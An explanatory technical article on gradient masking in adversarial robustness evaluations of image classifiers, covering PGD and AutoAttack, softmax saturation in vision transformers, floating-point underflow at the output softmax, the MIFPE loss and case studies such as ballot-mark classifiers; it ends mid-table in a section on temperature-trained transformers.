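# Gradient masking in robustness evaluation of vision transformers

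## Gradient attacks and attention in vision transformers

Gradient masking occurs when a neural network's gradients are zero, tiny or misleading, so attacks that follow them fail even though inputs that would fool the network exist. It is mainly a measurement problem, because researchers usually measure how well an image classifier resists hostile changes to its input by attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly. When masking makes the attack fail, that count is too high and the classifier looks safer than it is.

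Gradient masking is older than the vision transformer, a type of image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2020. But transformers rely heavily on the softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and a softmax can reduce a gradient to almost nothing. Earlier image classifiers typically had a softmax only at the output, while a vision transformer also has one in every attention head.

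### Adversarial examples and PGD

An adversarial example is an image that a model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. The usual limit on this difference is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attack may make to any pixel. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an attack may change every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. Papers often write ε as a fraction of 255, the maximum brightness value in an ordinary image file. A common budget is 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person comparing the two images will normally see no difference.

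A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send in images and look at the outputs, or train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the resulting images also fool the target. A white-box attacker can do all of this too, so a white-box attack should do at least as well.

For an image x with true class y, the attack looks for a change δ that solves

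$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

where L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of L with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

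$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The step size α, such as 2/255, sets how far each pixel moves. If a pixel's total change exceeds the budget, the projection Π reduces it to the maximum allowed. The attack starts from the original image or a random point within the budget.

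PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients do not slow it down. An entry of 10⁻³⁰ moves its pixel by the full step size α, just as an entry of 10 would. An entry of exactly zero leaves its pixel unchanged. If every entry is zero, the image does not change, so every later step computes the same zeros and the attack makes no further progress. In exact arithmetic, a softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but floating-point rounding can produce these values and turn a small gradient that PGD could have used into zero.

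There were good reasons to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better solutions. But this is no reason to trust PGD where the gradients themselves are unreliable.

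### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, since a better one might have succeeded. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noting that a defender has to show that no attack works when an attacker needs only one that does.

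The upper bound that an attack places on robust accuracy can be very loose. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked a large vision transformer that classified 99.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 0.031, its robust accuracy was 56.3% under FGSM, 1.2% under PGD, and 0% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Gradient masking is not needed to explain these figures, since FGSM takes only one step and is a weak attack, but an evaluator who had stopped at FGSM would have overestimated the transformer's robustness.

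### Losses and AutoAttack

PGD also depends on the loss it climbs. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, the output logits z, and a softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, or minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient:

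$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the model is very confident and correct, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every coefficient in the gradient formula is close to zero. Finite-precision arithmetic can then round the whole gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes none of its decisions. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

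The margin loss avoids the output softmax altogether. It is the best wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit,

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

and it is positive exactly when a wrong class has overtaken the right one. Its gradient is a plain difference of two logit gradients, with no coefficient that shrinks as confidence grows. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible objectives for their attack and found the logit margin the most effective, which is why many papers call it the Carlini-Wagner loss. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested under an L∞ budget (the per-pixel limit described above), their best standard version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. The margin loss is not immune to trouble, because it still changes when someone multiplies all the logits by a constant, and an extreme enough constant could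 in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits so that the constant cancels.

Their AutoAttack packages these ideas into a standard test with no settings to tune. It consists of four attacks:

- a self-adjusting PGD on cross-entropy, which halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
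- the same algorithm on a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. An adaptive attack, designed for the model under test, may lower the accuracy further.

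### What gradient masking means

The term "gradient masking" comes from work on black-box attacks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used it for defences that build a model without useful gradients, for example by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not make it less sensitive, and that an attacker can find those directions on a substitute model. In one test, they used adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, with a small budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, FGSM on the network's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while adversarial examples from a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained with a budget of 0.3, both figures fell below 2%, so they did not regard all adversarial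 training as masking.

In early 2018, Athalye and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for the special case of gradient masking in which a defence's design necessarily causes the masking. Such designs use operations with no usable derivative, randomness, or very deep repeated computation. Of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

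Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used the term more broadly for any defence that makes the gradient useless to an attack, for example by making it too small, too noisy or wrong in direction, whether or not anyone intended it. This wider sense suits vision transformers better, because several of the cases involve models that nobody designed to resist attack. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found such accidental masking in ordinary classifiers of ballot marks. They define masking as an incorrect estimate of the gradient during a white-box attack, which fits their case but is too narrow in general, since a correct gradient can also mislead. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) allows for this by defining masking as a local gradient that does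 not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

An attack can also fail because of mistakes in the attack itself, and the model's gradients may be fine. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last image it had tried, even when an earlier one had already fooled the model. They also point to evaluations that ran PGD for only 7 or 10 steps.

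### Three causes of masking

Sometimes the gradient is computed wrongly. The true derivative may be small but usable, and rounding stores it as zero. Or the model may contain an operation with no derivative, so the software returns an error or a meaningless number. Athalye and colleagues call both cases "shattered gradients". Attackers can repair the calculation by rescaling the logits, as Croce and Hein did, or by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the model unchanged but replaces the problematic operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

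Goodfellow's example of correct gradients on a nearly flat loss is a staircase function that rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels before classification. The picture barely changes and the classifier stays as vulnerable as before, but the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Extra numerical precision would not help, because zero is the correct derivative.

A saturated softmax puts nearly all its weight on one entry, which makes its exact derivative close to zero but not equal to it. Defensive distillation, an early defence, worked by making the inputs to the output softmax larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner shrank those inputs again and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The attack then produced their chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

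PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so small gradients should not stop it on their own. They become a problem when they are rounded to zero. They can also matter when only one part of the model has saturated, because larger contributions from the other parts determine the sign.

Correct gradients can still lead an attack to a poor local optimum. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined a convolutional network trained on images from a single-step attack. Its gradients had an average norm of 0.17, against 0.10 for an ordinary network of the same design, so the loss was not flat. However, the loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient there gave little idea of the loss further out. At ε = 16/256, a single-step attack using the network's own gradients produced an error rate of 26.6%. The same attack produced a higher error rate, 36.3%,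 when it was computed on a different, undefended network and then transferred, even though it used less information about the network under attack.

Iterative attacks can get stuck in a similar way, on a loss surface with many small peaks or in a flat region that contains no adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues classify this as a failure of the attack's optimisation and suggest using a different loss. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the attack would still follow the same unhelpful direction.

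### Where the softmaxes are in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies an architecture designed for text to pieces of an image. The model cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a token, which in the ViT-Base model is a vector of 768 numbers. The model then puts an extra "class token" in the sequence and adds a learned position code to each token. All 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward network. After the last layer, a classification head converts the class token into logits.

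Attention is how the tokens exchange information. Every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these as the rows of matrices Q, K and V gives the formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The matrix QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing these products by √d, where d is the dimension of the queries and keys, gives the attention logits. A softmax over each row converts one token's logits into weights, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the value vectors. Each attention head performs this computation. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so an image passes through 144 attention softmaxes of 197 rows each before the output softmax.

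The factor √d is meant to prevent the softmax from saturating. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions with extremely small gradients. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In ViT-Base d is 64, so a typical dot product would be around 8 in size, and dividing by √64 brings it back to about 1. A more recent textbook treatment, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), gives the same reason for the scaling. But the queries and keys in a trained model need not satisfy these assumptions, and training can make them arbitrarily large.

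Whether a softmax saturates depends on the logit gap Δ, the largest input minus the second largest. The second-largest weight is e^(−Δ) times the largest, so when the gap in the attention logits is 10, the second-largest weight is less than a twenty-thousandth of the largest. The head's output is then almost exactly the value of one token. A gradient still flows back through that value, but almost none flows back through the attention weights, so an attack gets little information about how to shift the head's attention to a different token.

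An attacker can avoid saturation at the output by switching to the margin loss, which does not use the output softmax. This does not fix saturation inside the attention heads, because the logits depend on those heads, and any loss computed from the logits sends its gradient back through all 144 of them. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks are therefore affected too; only Square Attack uses no gradient. A saturated head usually doesn't produce a zero gradient at the image, because each layer also has a residual connection that carries its input past the attention step unchanged. The gradient at the pixels can look normal, and PGD can take full steps, even when the contribution from the saturated attention weights is almost entirely missing.

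## Floating-point error at the output softmax

Floating-point error at the output softmax can account for much or all of a model's apparent robustness. Researchers have also used it to explain weaker attacks on other models, but the evidence fits that explanation poorly.

### How the gradient shrinks

The probabilities from the output softmax add up to 1, so p_y − 1 is minus the sum of all the other probabilities. Putting this into the cross-entropy gradient gives

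$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Each term points towards one wrong class and away from the true class, and its weight is the wrong class's probability. Suppose the model is correct and its output logit gap is Δ. Every wrong class's logit is then at least Δ below z_y, so p_i is at most e^(−Δ). With K classes,

$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} \rVert \le (K-1)\,e^{-\Delta}\,\max_{i \neq y} \lVert \nabla_x (z_i - z_y) \rVert.$$

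The bound falls exponentially as the gap grows. With ten classes, the weights add up to at most 0.0004 at a gap of 10 and about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ at a gap of 100.

### Underflow and rounding to 1

Floating-point numbers have limited digits and a limited exponent range, so each format has a smallest positive number it can hold. In 16-bit arithmetic, this number is 2⁻²⁴. The exponential e^(−Δ) falls below it when Δ exceeds the underflow threshold λ = 24 ln 2, or about 16.64. The threshold is 149 ln 2 for 32-bit numbers and 1074 ln 2 for 64-bit numbers. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023), the main study of how this arithmetic affects attacks, gives the same values.

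The limited number of significant digits causes a different error. To compute the true class's probability, software divides 1 by 1 + e^(−m), where m is the true class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the others. With two classes, m equals Δ, and with more it is somewhat smaller. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives exactly 1, so the probability rounds to 1 once m passes about 16.6. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the corresponding limit as 36.7 for 64-bit numbers and 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with very few significant digits.

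| Format | Smallest positive number | Underflow threshold λ | m at which p_y rounds to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 2⁻²⁴ | 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.64 | 11 ln 2 ≈ 7.6 |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ | 149 ln 2 ≈ 103.28 | 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.6 |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ | 1074 ln 2 ≈ 744.44 | 53 ln 2 ≈ 36.7 |

By coincidence, 24 ln 2 is both the point at which a 32-bit probability rounds to 1 and the underflow threshold in half precision, which matters for attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

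The thresholds depend on rounding and on hardware and software settings. A value just below the smallest positive number may round up to it, which adds as much as ln 2 to λ. The smallest numbers in each format, called "subnormals", are stored with fewer digits, and some hardware and software settings replace them with zero. This lowers the 32-bit threshold to 126 ln 2, about 87.3. Barron and colleagues likewise place underflow near 88.

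### A worked example

Barron and colleagues give an example with three classes whose logits are 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is the true one. The gap is 18, so each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹⁸, or 1.52 × 10⁻⁸. The exact gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the three logits is

$$(-3.05,\ 1.52,\ 1.52) \times 10^{-8}.$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1. The true class's probability comes out as exactly 1 and the loss as 0, and the computed gradient is

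$$(0,\ 1.52,\ 1.52) \times 10^{-8}.$$

The wrong classes keep accurate gradients because the software computes their tiny probabilities directly, without adding them to 1, and nothing underflows. But the term that should push the true class's logit down is missing, which can reverse the attack. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit at a rate of 4 and each wrong class's logit at a rate of 1. Brightening widens the gap, so the attack should darken the pixel, and the exact derivative of the loss is −9.1 × 10⁻⁸. The computed derivative is +3.0 × 10⁻⁸, so PGD brightens the pixel instead.

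Multiplying the logits by ten makes the gap 180. Since e⁻¹⁸⁰ is about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹, far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, all three entries are zero and PGD does not move. Switching to 64 bits would restore only the wrong classes' terms, because a 64-bit number can hold 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹ but the true class's probability still rounds to 1.

An evaluator who looks only for zero gradients would therefore miss the first failure. Standard deep-learning software doesn't prevent this failure. It subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, which prevents overflow, but *Grokking or Glitching* (2026) reports that PyTorch's cross-entropy still returns a true-class gradient of exactly zero. Barron and colleagues' fix computes the true class's gradient as the negative of the sum of the other classes' gradients. This stays accurate until the exponentials underflow, so it would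 repair the example with a gap of 18 but not the one with a gap of 180.

### Why logits become so large

Ordinary training can unintentionally enlarge the gap. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits further lowers the cross-entropy without changing any decision. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that after small networks fit the data on arithmetic tasks, their training gradient aligns strongly with the direction that scales up the logits. The logits grew until the true class's gradient rounded to zero and learning stopped. Training a transformer at a high softmax temperature can also enlarge the gap. Barron and colleagues note that margins as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

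The clearest case among adversarial defences is "neural level sets", whose CIFAR-10 logits Croce and Hein rescaled. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, trained it by moving the decision boundary directly. Each training step finds points on the boundary, works out how they shift as the weights change, and pushes the boundary at least a set distance away from each correctly classified training image. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't move the boundary, so this loss doesn't limit their size, which is probably why they became so large.

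Yu and Xu measured the output logit gaps of three models on CIFAR-10. The gaps were below 1 in a model trained with hypersphere embedding and about 2 to 10 in one trained with TRADES, both forms of adversarial training. In the neural level sets model, most gaps were in the thousands, and some reached about 25,000. Gaps that large exceed λ even in 64-bit arithmetic. Croce and Hein's rescaling worked because dividing by 1,000 reduces a gap of 10,000 to 10.

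The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 reduced this only to 79.12%. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, with everything else unchanged, reduced it to 40.07%. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 47.99% in Croce and Hein's evaluation, over 30 points lower than PGD on cross-entropy. The defence's developers were not misled by the higher figure, and Croce and Hein list their published robust accuracy as 43.17%.

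All the models that Yu and Xu attacked are convolutional, including the neural level sets model, which is a ResNet-18. The derivation above applies to any classifier with an output softmax, including a vision transformer, but these measurements don't show how often transformers have gaps this large.

### Fixing the gap during an attack

Two of the three models had gaps far below the 32-bit λ, yet PGD on cross-entropy still overestimated their robustness, though by less than it did for the third. Yu and Xu wrote in their slides that underflow "can not explain all cases" and proposed that rounding errors explain the rest.

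To test this, they ran PGD with the gap held at a chosen value T. At every step they multiplied the output logits by c = T/Δ before the softmax and treated c as a constant when computing the gradient. The image, network and other settings did not change with T. They attacked the TRADES model for 100 steps at each of many values of T.

When T was above λ, the perturbation was zero and the measured robust accuracy equalled the clean accuracy. The attack was strongest with T around 1 and weakened again as T approached zero. Yu and Xu also computed the relative error of a half-precision gradient in a two-class problem, which followed a similar curve with its minimum near T = 1. They concluded from this similarity that relative error is a critical cause of overestimated robustness.

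Their remedy is a loss they call MIFPE, for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors". It is ordinary cross-entropy on rescaled output logits:

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}}(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T}{\Delta}\,z,\; y\right), \qquad T = 1,$$

again with Δ treated as a constant during differentiation. The gap is now always 1. In a ten-class problem the true class's probability then lies between 0.23 and 0.73 as long as the model is correct, so it cannot round to 1, and the runner-up's probability cannot underflow. MIFPE leaves the attention logits alone, so it would not help with the underflow that some researchers allege inside attention heads.

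The MIFPE correction makes even a single-step attack much stronger. When Yu and Xu added it to FGSM, robust accuracy fell from 79.83% to 49.76%. The caption of the table reporting this result names TRADES, but the table's other figures clearly belong to the neural level sets model.

### The best scale according to T-MIFPE

Yu and Xu chose T = 1 from their experiments. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to derive the best value. They regrouped the gradient so that the difference between the runner-up's logit and the true class's logit has the coefficient

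$$g(t) = c\,(1 - p_y), \qquad c = t/\Delta,$$

where p_y is the probability after rescaling. They assumed that rounding adds an error of at most a fixed size, 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁵² in 64-bit. The relative error is then smallest where g is largest. Setting the derivative of g to zero gives

$$t^{*} = \frac{\Delta\,B\,(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\max})}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{\max})\,e^{c(z_j - z_{\max})}.$$

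T-MIFPE is MIFPE with T = t*, recomputed at every step. B and S depend on c and therefore on t, so the formula is an equation that must be solved for t*. But Yu and colleagues treat B and S as constants when they argue that the solution is a maximum. With two classes, the equation reduces to t = 1 + e^(−t), whose solution is about 1.28. With ten classes, t* is at most about 2.1, reached when all nine wrong classes are equally close. So T = 1 was already near the theoretical optimum.

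This formula applies while the model still classifies the image correctly. Once an untargeted attack has succeeded, Yu and colleagues use the largest scale at which the true class's exponential does not underflow, or 1, whichever is larger. Further progress on a misclassified image does not change robust accuracy.

The neural level sets model had 40.12% accuracy under T-MIFPE and 79.12% under cross-entropy PGD. For AutoAttack, Yu and colleagues list 39.77%, taken from the RobustBench leaderboard, while Croce and Hein's original run gave 40.22%. Cross-entropy PGD therefore overstated the model's robustness by at least 39 percentage points, based on the lowest figure.

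Nearly all of this gain comes from avoiding underflow rather than from the choice of scale. The plain margin loss reached 40.07%, slightly better than T-MIFPE. MIFPE scored 40.06% in the 2023 paper and 40.15% in the 2025 paper, which used a different step-size schedule. That difference is larger than T-MIFPE's 0.03-point advantage over MIFPE in the 2025 paper. On other models, T-MIFPE usually improved on MIFPE by less than 0.1 points, and on two ImageNet models it did slightly worse. Yu and colleagues call the gains modest, and they tested only untargeted attacks.

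### Does rounding explain the rest?

Increasing the precision is a natural test of the rounding explanation. Yu and Xu repeated the fixed-gap attack on the TRADES model in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. The point at which underflow stopped the attack moved, as expected, but the curves otherwise had a similar shape, and the result for ordinary PGD hardly changed. Yu and Xu concluded that higher precision is not a practical solution, but the results are also evidence against rounding as the cause.

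The TRADES model's gaps did not exceed 10. At a gap of 10 with one close rival, 1 − p_y is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and 32-bit rounding near 1 changes it by around 0.1%, which is too little to alter many signs. In 64-bit arithmetic the error is about half a billion times smaller. If such errors made cross-entropy weaker than MIFPE, the difference should have disappeared in 64 bits, but it did not.

Yu and colleagues' theory has the same difficulty. It predicts the same best scale in every format, which agrees with the similar curves, because the precision only multiplies the error bound by a constant. But the bound is tiny in 64-bit arithmetic, so the theory does not explain why the scale would matter there. It also assumes a fixed rounding error, which is too pessimistic for the wrong classes, because their small probabilities keep their relative accuracy until they approach underflow.

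Higher precision helps where rounding is the problem. Prieto and colleagues computed the softmax in 64 bits during training. In their experiments the gap kept growing, so the higher limit made the true class's gradient vanish later, and the networks learned more before they stopped. In the neural level sets model, by contrast, typical gaps exceed the limits of all three formats.

Rescaling also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes, regardless of precision. When the gap is T, a class whose logit is twice as far below the top as the runner-up's gets e^(−T) times the runner-up's weight. At T = 8 that is 0.03%, so the attack targets almost only the runner-up, much as it would with the margin loss. At T = 1 it is 37%, and several classes contribute. As T approaches zero, the weights of all the wrong classes become equal, including those the attack has little chance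 of reaching. An attack could therefore be strongest at a moderate T even in exact arithmetic, and the curve would look much the same in 32 and 64 bits.

Yu and Xu scaled the TRADES model's logits so that only a chosen number had exponentials above zero, and found that the attack became stronger as more logits took part. The strongest attack beat the weakest by little more than one percentage point. Including more logits requires a smaller scale, which also evens out the weights of all the classes. At the larger scales, the runner-up's gap can exceed 16.6, and the true class's term is then lost to rounding. The result is consistent with the idea that more classes help, but the experiment does not isolate the number of classes as the cause.

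The comparison with the margin loss is more informative because that loss has no softmax, so neither softmax error can affect it. The table gives Yu and Xu's results for four CIFAR-10 models after 100 steps. The ResNet-50 is an adversarially trained model from the Robustness software package, and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio.

| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Best known |
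|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14% | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| ResNet-50 (Robustness) | 87.03% | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |

On the neural level sets model, where underflow is certain, MIFPE and the margin loss perform nearly equally. On the other three models, MIFPE beats the margin loss by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Avoiding softmax errors cannot explain this advantage, because the margin loss has no such errors either. On the ResNet-50, even unscaled cross-entropy does better than the margin loss, which suggests that the additional wrong classes that cross-entropy includes are useful there.

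Spreading the weight over more classes is not always better, however. The hypersphere model's gaps are below 1, so MIFPE scales up its logits and concentrates the weight on the nearest classes, but robust accuracy is still 7.6 points lower than with cross-entropy. On the TRADES model, MIFPE initially shrinks the logits and spreads the weight more widely. In both cases, the weight is moderately balanced between the runner-up and the other classes.

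Yu and Xu also examined behaviour near the decision boundary, following images on which cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. With cross-entropy, the true class's lead fell quickly towards zero but stayed positive, whereas with MIFPE it fell below zero. They attributed this to rounding errors that grow near the boundary. But the true class's probability there is well below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic represents all the important coefficients to about seven digits. The more likely reason seems to be that MIFPE divides by a gap that is approaching zero, which shifts nearly all the weight to the class about to overtake the true class, although Yu and Xu did not test this.

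The MIFPE loss is useful to an evaluator whichever explanation is right, and it came close to the best known results with only 100 steps. The explanation matters more for interpreting results. A collapse like the one in the neural level sets model, together with output gaps above λ, is evidence of floating-point masking, but cross-entropy PGD doing a few points worse than MIFPE is not evidence on its own.

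### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Undefended models can also produce such gaps. Mahmood and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. With 40 × 50 pixel images and only two classes, networks easily reach more than 99.9% accuracy on clear examples. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles and recorded every step at which the whole gradient was zero.

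For a ResNet-20 trained on clear examples, all 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the first step. For a small convolutional network, all 500 marked bubbles had a zero gradient and none of the empty ones did. For a linear classifier, no image had a zero gradient. Where every image in a group had a zero gradient, the model's average confidence was exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Random starting points did not reliably fix the problem, because zero gradients were so frequent that they could recur after the first step.

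Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to the softmax by recomputing the last layer by hand for two similar marks. The gradient was zero for the first, which had logits of 49.218 and −48.582 (a gap of 97.8), but nonzero for the second, which had a gap of 36.6. The first gap is below the 32-bit λ of 103.28, so a 32-bit subnormal could have represented the wrong class's probability, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. An exact zero at that gap implies that the software or hardware replaced subnormals with zero, which lowers the threshold to about 87.3. At a gap of 36.6, the wrong class's term is nonzero, but the true class's probability still rounds to 1 in 32 bits, so that gradient was probably also incomplete.

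The researchers also suspected TensorFloat-32, a format with fewer significant digits that some graphics processors use for speed, of contributing to the zeros. It may have made them more frequent, but a hand calculation showed that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is enough to produce them. The researchers did not test 64-bit arithmetic.

To get around the problem they turned to Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio, usually called the DLR loss:

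$$\mathrm{DLR}(z, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. A two-class model has no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator. What remains is the margin loss, and that was enough here.

They compared cross-entropy with the modified DLR loss in AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. On a ResNet-20 whose training data also included ambiguous marks, cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 16.8% at ε = 4/255, 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At 255/255 the attack can replace the image with any other, yet cross-entropy still left 64.4%. The modified DLR loss left 0% at every budget they tried.

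Some of the measured robustness was real, even though the first-step gradient was zero for every image. The ResNet-20 trained only on clear examples withstood small changes well, at least against the better attack, which used the modified DLR loss. Its accuracy under that attack was 99.5% at 16/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, and fell to zero only at 255/255. Under cross-entropy it kept 100% accuracy at every budget, including 255/255, so that attack was plainly failing.

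The study also included two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins, and masking was almost absent from both. CaiT's robust accuracy under the two losses never differed by more than 0.2 points. For Twins, the only large difference was at 4/255 in the version trained with ambiguous marks, where robust accuracy was 24.3% under cross-entropy and 1.1% under the modified DLR loss. Mahmood and colleagues did not report gradient counts or output logit gaps for the transformers, so it is unclear why cross-entropy worked better on them. Smaller output gaps would be enough to explain it. The result does not show that the architecture itself offers any protection, because it covers only two transformers on one simple task.

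## A transformer trained at high temperature

Mahmood and colleagues found little masking in their two ballot transformers, but a vision transformer can also lose its gradient at the output softmax. The clearest example involves temperature, a number τ that divides the logits before the softmax. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) reported that training at a high temperature made a small vision transformer almost immune to PGD, without adversarial training. A gradient-free attack shows that nearly all of this robustness is false.

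### The experiment

Xuan and colleagues started from a ViT-small pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K image collection. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 100. They also trained a convolutional ResNet-50 from scratch. The temperature appeared only in the training loss,

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

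and they set τ back to 1 to test and attack the models. They used 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy (PGD-20) and a Carlini-Wagner attack, both with ε = 8/255.

The second author's master's thesis, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data* (Yang, 2024), covers the same experiment and adds more attacks, including AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD on cross-entropy (APGD-CE) and the gradient-free Square Attack. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

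| Model and dataset | τ | Clean | PGD-20 | APGD-CE | Carlini-Wagner | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 98.29% | 0% | 0.21% | 31.69% | 2.69% |
| | 10 | 98.06% | 89.07% | 84.99% | 31.89% | 3.44% |
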